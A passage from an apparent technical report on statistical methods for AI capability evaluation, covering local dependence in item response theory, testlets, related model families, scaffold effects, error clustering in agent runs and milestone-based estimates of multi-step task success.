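Other studies differ on the direction of the error in discrimination. DeMars cites Terry Ackerman's 1987 finding that discrimination estimates were too high when a subset of items was locally dependent. Bradlow and colleagues found them too low for items in testlets and too high for independent items. The results probably differ because ignoring dependence has two opposite effects. Averaging over γ flattens the curves, which lowers the estimates. But in the 2PL model, items correlate only through ability, so fitting the extra correlation between dependent items may raise their estimated discriminations. The second effect can be larger than the first if most of the items that measure ability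 belong to one dependent group.

Tuerlinckx and De Boeck noted that dependent items also contain less information about ability than the same number of independent ones. In a small example from Sideridis, 94 psychology students solved a series of tangram puzzles. The fifth puzzle looked less difficult once the analysis allowed for a link between it and the fourth.

### Adding items to the same testlets

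DeMars made the test longer by adding new testlets. Adding items to existing testlets helps less, because a test taker's advantage or handicap on each testlet stays the same.

With enough items, an analyst would know the sum θ + γ almost exactly for each testlet, but would still have to separate θ from γ. Averaging these sums over J testlets gives an estimate whose variance across test takers is 1 + σ²/J, of which ability contributes 1. Reliability therefore can't exceed

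1 / (1 + σ²/J)

With σ² = 1, reliability cannot exceed 0.83 for five testlets or 0.91 for ten, however many items each contains. Treating the items as independent would produce a reliability estimate that approaches 1 as the testlets get longer, so the overestimate would grow. For a benchmark built from five codebases, adding five new codebases would improve reliability more than adding hundreds of bugs to the existing ones.

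Adding test takers doesn't solve this problem either. It makes the item parameter estimates more precise, but the flattened discriminations converge to the wrong values, and each test taker's ability estimate still depends on the same few testlets.

Analysts can reduce these errors by including the testlets in the IRT model. Luo describes a 2005 study in which Wen-Chung Wang and Mark Wilson simulated testlets with σ² between 0.25 and 1 and accurately recovered the parameters of the Rasch testlet model with either 200 or 500 test takers. But adding unnecessary effects can make estimates less accurate. When DeMars fitted a bifactor model to 25 independent items, the typical error in estimated difficulty rose from 0.09 to 0.14.

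### Reading and mathematics examinations

The same overconfidence occurs with real examinations. *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests* (Sireci, Thissen and Wainer, 1991) examined two reading comprehension tests built from four testlets and found that traditional calculations, which ignored the testlets, substantially overestimated the reliability of both. With only four testlets, even a moderate testlet variance (σ²) of 0.5 would limit reliability to 0.89.

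DeMars compared IRT models on PISA 2000 data from 5,000 students per subject. The mathematics test had 15 items, all but one of them in testlets of two to four. Its estimated reliability was 0.80 when the analysis ignored the testlets and 0.75 when it accounted for them. The reading test had 40 items in 14 testlets, and the estimates were 0.89 and 0.87. These data alone can't show which estimates are right because the students' true abilities are unknown, but the simulations suggest that the lower ones are closer.

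The difference was larger in mathematics, even though people usually associate testlets with reading passages. Skuza likewise found that positive dependence in PISA was as common in mathematics as in reading. Some testlets showed no dependence despite their shared material, and some pairs of items from different testlets were dependent. An evaluator therefore can't identify dependent items just by checking which ones share a document or codebase.

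Skuza also found that dependence differed among 24 countries. High positive dependence within testlets was more common in Greece, while positive dependence between testlets was greater in high-performing countries such as Finland, Japan and Korea. He suggests differences in curriculum, teaching or test administration as possible causes. Dependence between two items can therefore vary with who takes the test. A correlation measured on one developer's AI models may not hold for another developer's models, since their training data differ.

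### Why AI models are not like separate students

These simulations draw each test taker independently, and students in an examination are at least separate people. But AI models derived from one base model don't provide independent evidence, which affects how an analyst should interpret Q3.

When items are independent, Q3 varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of independent test takers. The largest sample in the safety benchmark study described earlier had 192 AI models. If those models were independent, the standard deviation would be about 0.07. If they were instead 12 families of 16 near-copies, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the standard deviation would be about 0.29. A Q3 of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of dependence between items if the models were independent, but could easily arise by chance if they came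 from 12 families.

The simulation method that Christensen and colleagues recommend would miss this problem and produce a cut-off that is too low if the analyst simulated 192 independent models. Using one model from each family would avoid this but leave a much smaller sample. Simulating families that resemble the real ones would keep all the data, but the analyst would have to know how closely the models are related.

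The evidence also covers only some kinds of dependence. DeMars simulated items that share an unobserved trait, so the results are weak evidence about agents whose later steps use files or passwords from earlier ones. Ignoring dependence should still make estimates look too precise on benchmarks that reuse material, because it counts the same evidence more than once, but the sizes of the errors may be quite different.

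### Sound rankings and wrong probabilities

Mild dependence may matter little to people who use benchmarks mainly to rank AI models. In the PISA data, ability estimates from the different IRT models correlated at 0.99 or higher. In DeMars's 25-item simulations, switching from the independent-items model to the bifactor model raised the correlation between estimated and true ability only from about 0.88 to 0.89. DeMars concluded that any of the models was satisfactory for estimating ability, apart from the inflated reliability.

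The ranking changes little because all the IRT models use the same results, and most test takers who answer more items correctly get a higher estimate under each model. With many testlets, a test taker's advantages on some also tend to offset handicaps on others. But a correlation of 0.99 between two sets of estimates doesn't mean either is accurate, since both contain nearly the same errors. With a reliability of 0.75, the correlation between estimated and true ability is only about 0.87, so the order of test takers with similar scores remains uncertain.

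Even a perfect ranking wouldn't tell an evaluator how likely an AI model is to complete every step of an attack. Suppose a strong model succeeds at each of four steps with probability 0.5, and a weak model with probability 0.1. The strong model ranks first whether or not the steps are dependent, but the probabilities of completing the attack are very different:

| AI model | Steps independent | Score correlation of 0.5 |
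|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6.25% | 20% |
| Weak | 0.01% | About 0.9% |

The strong model is 625 times as likely as the weak one to complete the attack if the steps are independent, but only about 22 times as likely with the correlation.

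## Evidence from language model and agent benchmarks

Two papers from the same 2026 machine learning conference tested local independence on thousands of language models. One counted strongly dependent pairs of items and concluded that local independence holds reasonably well. The other looked for any dependence at all and found that some remained under all six descriptions of the models' abilities that it tried. These conclusions can both be right because the papers used different criteria.

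### Five benchmarks with few strongly dependent pairs

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built ATLAS, an adaptive test that chooses the most informative benchmark items for each language model. They used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face. To check their IRT model, they calculated Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals, and an adjusted Q3, which corrects for the average Q3.

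| Benchmark | Subject | Language models | Items | Average Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Completing everyday descriptions | 3,467 | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3,775 | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 4,635 | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | Science questions | 3,747 | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
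| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 4,680 | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of item pairs is dependent, probably because those items share a template or topic. The overall fit was also acceptable or good on every benchmark. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) ranged from 0.044 to 0.069, where lower is better and values up to 0.08 usually count as acceptable.

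The near-zero averages are weak evidence of local independence, because Q3 averages close to zero by construction (see the previous section) and a few strongly dependent pairs barely change the average. If 1.1% of ARC's pairs had a Q3 of 0.3 and the rest had a Q3 of zero, the average would be 0.003.

Li and colleagues also filtered out items that over 95% of models answered correctly and items whose results had a correlation below 0.1 with the total score. A group of items that depended on some unrelated skill would tend to correlate weakly with the total, so the filter may have removed some of the dependence before anyone measured it.

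### What 1% of pairs can mean

If Li and colleagues compared every pair of items in each benchmark, each item is strongly dependent on an average of about 56 other items in HellaSwag and 9 in ARC. These averages are the share of dependent pairs multiplied by the number of other items. However, Li and colleagues fitted the IRT model separately to batches of at least 100 items, and if they compared only items in the same batch, the average is about one on both benchmarks.

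The share doesn't show how the dependent pairs are arranged. If ARC's 839 items came in groups of about ten, with strong dependence within each group and none between groups, each item would depend on about nine of the other 838. That is 1.1% of pairs, the same as the reported share. The whole benchmark would then consist of testlets, even though about 99% of its pairs were independent.

In such a benchmark, four items chosen at random would come from four different groups about 94% of the time, and multiplying their success probabilities would then give the correct chance that all four succeed. The steps of an attack, however, have the same target and often need the same tools, so they are more like four items from one group. In the exact case described earlier, a residual correlation of one third raised the chance of four successes from about 6% to 20%.

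A cut-off of 0.20 is also high for samples this large. With 3,467 independent models, Q3 for a pair of independent items would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.017, so a Q3 of 0.1 would be strong evidence of dependence. Counting only pairs above 0.20 would miss it, even though dependence of this size can matter a lot when steps rarely succeed.

Local dependence should make reported standard errors too small, and the ATLAS results allow a rough test of this. In its strictest setting, the adaptive test stops when the reported standard error of ability falls to 0.1, or after 500 items. If that standard error were accurate, the absolute error would average about 0.08. Compared with estimates from the full benchmark, the average error was about twice that on HellaSwag (0.157) and WinoGrande (0.155), but 0.064 on TruthfulQA. Since TruthfulQA has the largest share of dependent pairs,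 dependence is probably not the main reason for the larger errors on the other two. Some of that error may come from very weak or very strong models, whose abilities are hard to estimate with any items.

Li and colleagues also split each benchmark randomly into halves and compared how the two halves ranked models by ability. The rank correlations ranged from 0.977 to 0.996. These figures may be slightly too high, because a random split puts items from the same group into both halves, so a model's advantage on that group raises its estimated ability in both. Keeping each group within one half would avoid this.

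### Six descriptions of ability

Hardy and colleagues studied the same leaderboard but six different benchmarks, with 20,743 items and 4,287 models submitted by March 2025. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies which abilities each item depends on, calculates the correlations between items that this structure implies, and compares them with the observed correlations. In each of 400 rounds, they drew a small random set of items from every benchmark and fitted six structures to those items.

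| Assumed structure | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.090 | 0.344 | 0.215 |
| One general ability | 0.059 | 0.760 | 0.131 |
| Benchmark abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.054 | 0.803 | 0.123 |
| Benchmark abilities that can correlate freely | 0.054 | 0.804 | 0.123 |
| Bifactor: a general ability and unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.113 |
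| Bifactor with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.043 | 0.886 | 0.096 |
| Conventional standard for good fit | at most 0.06 | at least 0.95 | at most 0.08 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a structure fits than one in which no items are correlated, with 1 as the best value. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the typical gap between predicted and actual correlations. Five of the six structures meet the standard for RMSEA, but none meets it for CFI or SRMR. An evaluator who looked only at RMSEA, the one fit statistic that both papers report, would have missed the problem. Hardy and colleagues warn that researchers calibrated these standards on much smaller samples, so missing one is weaker evidence of poor fit than it seems.

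They then tested whether each structure would fit significantly better if a given pair of items could have a residual correlation. Some pairs had residual correlations even under the best-fitting structures. With about 4,000 models, such a test can detect very weak dependence, so the result shows that dependence exists but not that it is large.

The SRMR better shows how large the dependence is. The correlations predicted by the bifactor structure were typically off by about 0.11. Hardy and colleagues measured correlations between the unobserved scores assumed to underlie pass/fail results. For items that half the models pass, an error of 0.11 in those correlations corresponds to about 0.07 in the correlations between the pass/fail results themselves. In the data of Li and colleagues, the 99th percentile of adjusted Q3 is between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on the benchmark, which would imply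 a standard deviation between 0.06 and 0.11 if Q3 were normally distributed. The comparison is rough because the statistics differ and the papers have no benchmark in common, but the typical dependence seems to be about equally weak in both. The papers disagree mainly about whether dependence of this size is a problem.

Near-duplicate items probably can't explain most of the unexplained correlations that Hardy and colleagues found. MMLU-Pro, the largest of their benchmarks, has 11,864 items. Even if they all came in groups of ten near-duplicates, a random draw of ten items would include two from the same group only about 3% of the time. The correlations therefore likely come from broader causes that affect many items slightly, which a count of strongly dependent pairs would miss.

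Benchmark names don't identify those causes very well either. Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis after randomly reassigning items to benchmarks. Adding group abilities to the single general ability raised the CFI from 0.760 to 0.843 with the real labels and to about 0.797 with random ones. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from the extra flexibility of the bifactor structure. An analyst who treats each benchmark as one testlet will leave a lot of dependence unmodeled.

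Some of the dependence between items is negative. The structures generally underestimated the correlations between items from different benchmarks, but they overestimated those between IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. A likely cause is the way developers adapt models for chat. Models listed as using a chat template, a standard format for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR. The MuSR difference was much less stable across analyses. If both differences hold, among models with the same general ability, those that succeed on an IFEval item are less likely to succeed on a MuSR item.

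Modelling dependence barely changed the ranking of test takers in the previous section's examination data, but the ranking of language models changed more. Hardy and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the leaderboard and their estimates of general ability, and only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Their estimates also adjust for model size, type of training and contributor, so dependence between items accounts for only part of the difference. The order was least stable among the strongest models, which evaluators of harm care about most.

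### Fine-tunes and merges

Many entries on the leaderboard are variants of the same base models. Developers fine-tune a base model (train it further on new data), merge it with another, or compress it, and then submit the result as a new model. Hardy and colleagues' coarsest classification sorts the models into 54 families and 714 contributing accounts, with an average of 79 models per family and six per account.

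One can estimate how much this reduces the evidence. Suppose two models from the same family have residuals on any single item that correlate at r, and the items themselves are independent. Q3 depends on the product of a model's residuals on two items, and these products correlate at r² between relatives. For N models in families of m, Q3 varies by chance as much as it would with

N / (1 + (m − 1)r²)

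independent models. With N = 4,287, m = 79 and r = 0.5, this is about 209. The standard deviation of Q3 for independent items is then 0.07, instead of the 0.015 that 4,287 separate models would give.

Related models make the counts of dependent pairs harder to interpret. On HellaSwag, the top 1% of adjusted Q3 values were 0.202 or higher. Locally independent items would produce the same cutoff by chance if the 3,467 models carried only as much information as about 130 independent ones, which is plausible for a leaderboard with so many fine-tunes. But chance would then put only about 0.03% of pairs above 0.30, and Li and colleagues found 0.2%. Some pairs are therefore probably dependent, but many of those between 0.20 and 0.30 may reflect the peculiarities of a few model families.

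The tests for leftover dependence have the same weakness. For a pair of items, the test statistic is roughly the number of models times the squared residual correlation, and values above 3.84 count as significant. A residual correlation of 0.1 gives a statistic of 43 with 4,287 independent models but 2.1 with 209. Hardy and colleagues call the problem pseudo-replication and allow for it when they estimate sources of variation and the effects of model size, but the factor analysis that revealed the leftover dependence has no such correction.

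Relatedness among models therefore weakens both conclusions. The general ability seems too strong to be an artefact of related models, but the evidence for any particular pair of items is much weaker than the same number of unrelated models would provide.

Li and colleagues estimated item parameters for ARC from 3,296 models, leaving out all 321 in the Mixtral family, and then tested the Mixtral models with those parameters. The average error in the ability estimates was 0.091, compared with 0.084 when they held out models at random. Item difficulties thus seem to carry over fairly well to an unfamiliar family. The experiment doesn't show whether pairs of items that are dependent in other families are also dependent in Mixtral. To find out, an analyst could identify the dependent pairs in half of the families and calculate Q3 for the same pairs in the other half.

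The leaderboard covers open models, most of them much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, and nearly all of its items are short questions that need no tools. Better statistics wouldn't make the results apply to those stronger systems.

### Adding a scaffold ability

For coding agents, the analyst must also account for the scaffold. *Agent psychometrics*, published in April 2026, uses results from four coding benchmarks and models the probability that an agent succeeds on a task as

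logit P = θₘ + θₛ − b

where θₘ is the ability of the language model, θₛ is the ability of the scaffold and b is the difficulty of the task. With ten language models and ten scaffolds, this formula needs 20 abilities, whereas ordinary IRT would need one for each of the 100 combinations. It can also predict the results of a combination that nobody has tested, as long as the data include both of its parts.

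The paper tests the formula on randomly held-out results and compares its predictions with those of ordinary IRT, which allows for a language model working unusually well or badly with a particular scaffold. It also tests the formula on held-out agents whose language model and scaffold both appear elsewhere in the data. It reports useful predictions for these unseen combinations and argues that adding the two abilities is the right way to combine them.

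Neither test checks for local independence, because both the additive formula and ordinary IRT assume that a scaffold helps equally on every group of tasks. In the earlier browser and debugger example, the additive formula would give both scaffolds the same θₛ and predict a success rate of about 60% on every group of tasks.

To detect such effects, the analyst needs another term:

logit P = θₘ + θₛ + γₛ₉ − b

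Here γ_sg is the extra help that scaffold s gives on task group g. Estimating it requires results from the same language models in at least two scaffolds, on at least two groups of tasks. The data in *Agent psychometrics* are poorly suited to this because only two of its four benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, include more than one scaffold.

A dedicated experiment would need many runs. Suppose an evaluator tests one language model in two scaffolds on two groups of tasks, with 100 runs for each of the four combinations and success rates near one half. The estimated difference between the two groups in the effect of switching scaffolds has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 on the logit scale. The true difference would be about that large if switching raised success from 50% to 60% in one group and lowered it from 60% to 50% in the other. The experiment could easily miss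 a smaller difference, and the evaluator would also need several tasks per group to be sure the result wasn't peculiar to one task.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

Another drawback of agents on public leaderboards is that their developers choose the scaffold. A strong language model may appear mostly in good scaffolds, which would make it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* avoids this problem by using a framework called Corral to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in the same two scaffolds, on tasks from eight scientific domains. One scaffold, ReAct, alternates written reasoning with actions, and the other calls tools through a structured interface.

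They also gave the language models separate questions to measure their knowledge and reasoning in each domain. A statistical model then predicted task success from these abilities, the domain, task breadth, the scaffold and verbosity. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the combination of domain and breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

The 1.5% is the scaffold's overall contribution, but local dependence comes from effects that differ between groups of tasks. A scaffold that helped in four domains and hurt equally in the other four would have an overall effect of zero. The study's headline figures don't include a separate share for these differing effects. In nearly every domain, scores range more widely across language models than across scaffolds, which makes very large scaffold effects in individual domains unlikely. But these ranges don't show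 which scaffold scored higher, so they can't be used to detect reversals between domains, which create negative dependence.

The two scaffolds also shared the feature that matters most here, their tools. Corral gives agents the same standardised tools, so neither scaffold could have a browser or debugger that the other lacked. The shares of variance also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. In one domain, the reasoning abilities of the strongest and weakest language models differed by more than 5.3 standard units, so a modest change in scaffold would account for little of the variance. The result is good evidence that switching between these two scaffolds matters less than switching between these three language models, but we can infer little from it about an attacker who builds specialised tools for one part of an attack.

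Neither study estimates scaffold effects by task group in a way that an evaluator could use in a harm path. Corral's design could produce such an estimate if the scaffolds had different tools.

### What tables of results leave out

Leaderboard data cannot show dependence caused by one step feeding the next, because the models answer each question separately and nothing carries over between items. GSM8K's problems each need several steps of arithmetic, but the leaderboard contains only one result per problem. Any residual correlation in these data must come from shared causes, such as similar training or similar questions. Two tasks can therefore have a Q3 of zero in these data and still be very strongly dependent when an agent does one after the other in the same run.

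Agent benchmarks involve long runs, but their published results usually record only whether the agent completed the whole task. Some analyses discard even more information. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents attempt each task several times, and the main analysis in *Agent psychometrics* counts the task as a success if at least half of the attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds in all five.

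Recording every step would help, but would not show what happens if someone changes the conditions. Suppose half of the models under test know a target's software well and succeed at step 1 with probability 0.9 and at step 2 with probability 0.6. The other half succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. For any one model, the steps are independent. Among all the runs that completed step 1, step 2 succeeds 56% of the time, because most of those runs come from models that know the software.

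That 56% is the correct probability of success at step 2, given success at step 1, for an attacker who picks one of these models at random and has it do both steps. If a human expert does step 1 instead, the models that reach step 2 are no longer selected by their success at step 1, and the success rate at step 2 is 40%. A direct effect of step 1 on step 2 could also produce the 56% in the table, but the rate would then stay at 56% if the expert supplied the same output. The recorded results are identical in the two cases, so an evaluator has to intervene in the runs to tell them apart.

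*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* includes an intervention of this type. Before a new run, the researchers inserted part of an earlier run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, into the agent's conversation history. They varied how much they inserted and whether the earlier run had succeeded. In domains where the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure, such as training a machine learning model to predict material properties, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In domains that required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, the success rate rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

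The first result is direct evidence that earlier steps can affect later success, since the language model, scaffold and task stayed the same. Steps from failed runs had little effect in the procedural domains, perhaps because agents recover from bad starts, or because the inserted steps contained no mistake, since a run that fails at the end can begin well. The gain from nearly complete runs is also hard to interpret, because a history that long may nearly contain the answer. Separating these possibilities requires experiments that change only the output of one known step.

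## Experiments on chains of dependent steps

Researchers can test whether steps are independent by running an agent on each step alone and on the whole chain, then comparing the chain's success rate with the product of the step rates. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *APIFlow-Bench* for 19 language models in one scaffold. On chains of 20 subtasks, the models succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with the 41.4% predicted from their success rates on single subtasks, a joint-to-product ratio of 1.8. Part of this gap, and possibly all of it, comes from how the benchmark grades chains.

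### Twenty subtasks in one simulated environment

The tasks imitate work that software does through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other. Each task takes place in a "world", a simulated set of services with its own data. In a typical task, a request fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to refresh the token, find the right address and return a particular reading. Eleven of the benchmark's 13 worlds contain a full chain of 20 subtasks. Wan and colleagues ran each subtask alone from a prepared state, and ran chains of every length from the start of each world. Each model attempted every task five times.

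Each chain's predicted success rate is the product of its subtasks' solo rates, calculated separately for each model and world and then averaged. This controls for ability more thoroughly than a single θ would, because a model's solo rates in a world already reflect both its general ability and any special aptitude for that world (γ in the testlet model). Differences between strong and weak models therefore can't produce the gap. Raising the overall solo rate of 92.9% to the 20th power would give only 23%, partly because that calculation ignores these differences.

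Rates based on five runs are noisy, but the noise doesn't bias the prediction, because each rate comes from separate runs. One solo task that no model ever passed could matter more. If its world is part of the comparison, the predicted rate is zero for every chain that includes the task, even if the chain can succeed without it. That could lower the overall prediction by about five percentage points.

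For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual success rates were nearly identical, at about 84%. This is weak evidence of independence, because large differences in individual worlds cancelled out and dependence has little effect on the overall rate when both steps usually succeed. If each step succeeds 92% of the time, even perfect dependence raises the chance that both succeed only from 85% to 92%.

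### Chains that don't need every step

The prediction assumes that an agent has to complete all 20 subtasks, but the grader checks only the answer and final state of the last subtask, plus any earlier results that the chain depends on. Few subtasks depend on earlier ones. In successful runs on 20-subtask chains, agents made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so they evidently skipped some of the work.

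If the chance of completing 20 independent subtasks is 41.4%, the chance of completing each one is about 95.7%. Seven subtasks at that rate would all succeed about 73% of the time, which is close to the success rate Wan and colleagues found. The steps could therefore be independent if the chains really required only about seven of their 20 subtasks. If all 20 were necessary, the chance of failing at a subtask after succeeding at all earlier ones would have to fall from 4.3% to about 1.5% to match that rate.

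Wan and colleagues mention selective grading as one cause of the gap. They also think a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle its later ones. Since the prediction already accounts for differences between models and worlds, this second cause would have to operate within runs. It could well do so, because an agent that has learned how a service formats its requests can use that knowledge for the rest of the chain, whereas an agent on a solo subtask has to learn it from scratch.

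The 74.4% also depends on the choice of worlds, since it covers only nine of the eleven. Wan and colleagues left out the other two because no model passed their 20-subtask chains and the grader there checked intermediate steps that the instructions didn't mention. A reference solution passes, so the chains are possible. But the grader also enforced intermediate steps most strictly in these two worlds, so leaving them out favours chains whose steps an agent can skip.

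Among the remaining nine worlds, two account for most of the failures. The published counts allow a further split:

| Tasks | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20-subtask chains, all eleven worlds | 1,045 | 60.9% |
| 20-subtask chains, nine worlds | 855 | 74.4% |
| 20-subtask chains, seven worlds with few failures | 665 | about 92% |
| Single subtasks, all worlds | about 22,900 | 92.9% |

In seven worlds, a chain of 20 subtasks was about as easy as a single one. In the other two, the models succeeded in 4% and 18% of runs, usually failing because the grader rejected their final answer after they had brought the services into the correct state. The average of 74.4% therefore combines seven worlds where chains nearly always succeed with two where they usually fail for this reason. Measuring dependence between steps would require telling the agents to complete every subtask, grading each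 one, and comparing the result with the same product.

In the repeated runs, failures tend to recur on the same tasks, so retrying a task helps less than the average success rate suggests. For the frontier models, the share of tasks passed in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate. If every task had the same 88% chance of success and runs were independent, a model would pass only 53% of tasks in all five runs. Some of the recurring failures come from the 18 chains, across all lengths, that no model passed.

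### Errors that follow errors

A success rate for a whole chain doesn't show what happens after a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, most with a label for every step. A step counts as an error if the agent's decision was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and led away from any path to a solution.

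| Type of task | Error rate after a correct step | Error rate after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If the overall error rate stays steady during a run, the correlation between neighbouring steps equals the difference between the two rates, which is 0.37 for software engineering and 0.53 for computer use. Both are far higher than the typical residual correlations between benchmark questions in the previous section, but they are not residual correlations themselves because the data combine different models and tasks.

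The clustering of errors makes error-free runs more common for a given overall error rate, as the general inequality for positive dependence implies. Runs on the software engineering tasks averaged 28 steps. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 4.8% of all steps would be errors, and about 42% of 28-step runs would have none. If steps were independent and the error rate were the same, only 25% would have none.

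Agents can often solve a task despite making a mistake. After a first mistake, software engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing software test exposes the mistake and a passing one confirms the repair, while computer-use agents often notice that something is wrong but can't tell whether they have fixed it. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat every error along a harm path as a failed step.

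Some runs may be worse throughout, because the task is hard or the model is weak, so we can't conclude that one error makes the next about 11 to 14 times as likely. Suppose that agents make errors on 60% of steps in one run out of 20 and on 2% of steps in the rest, and that no step affects the next. The error rate would then be 3.2% after a correct step and 37.5% after a wrong one, which is close to the software engineering figures.

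Rahman and colleagues asked language models to judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of mistakes judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This suggests that errors cause other errors, but the judges inferred causes from reading the runs and had no comparison run without the first error.

Errors may persist because agents often don't act on evidence against them. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. However, a language model did the annotation, and a sample of failed runs can't show how often agents correct their mistakes and succeed.

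A better test would shuffle the order of the labeled steps within each run. If errors cluster only because some runs are worse throughout, the two error rates would stay roughly the same. If a wrong step makes the next one worse, the rates would move closer together. A difficult stretch in the middle of a task would also bring them closer, so a researcher would still need to insert an error into some runs and leave others alone to establish the cause.

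### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Differences between tasks can also mislead people about the hazard, the chance of failing at the next point in a task given no failure so far. METR, a research organisation, plots an agent's success rate against the time humans need for each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these plots can't support the conclusion some analysts have drawn from them, that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on.

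A hypothetical agent attempts two kinds of task, equally common at every length. It gets through each hour of work with probability 0.9 on the easy kind and 0.3 on the hard kind. It therefore completes 60% of one-hour tasks (the average of 0.9 and 0.3) and 45% of two-hour tasks (the average of 0.81 and 0.09). Its chance of getting through an hour stays constant within each task, but the combined results make that chance appear to rise from 60% in the first hour to 75% in the second, because 45% is three quarters of 60%.

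Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. In this example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is also 45%, because each kind of task contributes the square of its hourly success rate. With a constant hazard, two successes at one length are as likely as one success at double that length. If the hazard rises during a task, one success at double the length is less likely than two at the original length, so the two probabilities match at less than double the length. If the hazard falls, they match at more than double.

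Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% confidence interval for the matching length lay entirely above double, so the data give no evidence of a declining hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, the intervals lay entirely below double, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which would indicate a rising hazard. In the newer release, three of the five frontier models with enough data also had intervals entirely below double, but none of the ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

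The test depends on several assumptions that can't be verified with these data, including that separate runs of a task are independent. If a faulty server causes several runs to fail together, two runs are more likely to both succeed for a given average success rate, and the hazard seems to rise when it doesn't. Zhao tried to detect this kind of correlation within batches, but the check had little statistical power.

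Another assumption is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. But human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for AI agents. A task that takes a human twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an agent from its first minute. Zhao therefore proposes running the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and inserted errors.

The two effects require opposite corrections to estimates of success along a harm path. If tasks differ in difficulty, multiplying average step rates underestimates success on long tasks. In the example above, it would give 36% for two-hour tasks instead of 45%. If the hazard rises within every task, multiplying the rates of the early steps overestimates that success. Both effects can occur at once and partly cancel out.

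### Starting agents from prepared states

When an agent almost never completes a task, even many full runs give little information about its success rate. If three steps each have a 10% chance of success given success at the earlier ones, the agent completes the whole task once in 1,000 runs on average, and 100 runs will usually include no success. Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed a milestone method for this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The evaluator divides the task into ordered steps, starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiplies the steps' success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. With 100 runs per step in the example above, the evaluator can expect about ten successes at each.

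This follows the exact rule for a harm path if the rates from prepared states equal the conditional step probabilities. Phuong and colleagues prepared the states with solutions written by humans. An expert's solution may be tidier than the files an agent would have left, which makes the next step easier. It may also make the step harder by organising the work in a way that confuses the agent. Suppose an agent completes the first half of a task 20% of the time, and then completes the second half 60% of the time from an expert's files but 30% of the time from its own. The method gives a 12% success rate for the whole task, when the true rate is 6%.

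*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the method with full runs on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and collected 100 samples per milestone. They started later milestones from states the agent had reached in earlier successful runs, which avoided the need for expert solutions. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but the test of the method is still useful.

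| What counts as a successful full run | Tasks whose true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval |
|---|---|
| Every milestone correct and in the prescribed order | 1 of 10 |
| Correct final answer | 7 of 10 |

When a full run had to follow the prescribed path, multiplying the milestone rates gave a good estimate of its success rate. Each rate came from runs that had already passed the previous milestone, so this result shows that conditional rates give good estimates when the starting states are realistic, but not that the steps were independent.

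The method consistently underestimated success when only the final answer mattered, because agents sometimes reached the answer by a route that the milestones didn't include. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, so they expect a larger bias in open-ended work such as debugging a big codebase. An attacker also cares only about the outcome, so an evaluator who tests a single path should add the other routes under an OR gate, or describe the estimate as the probability of success by that path alone.

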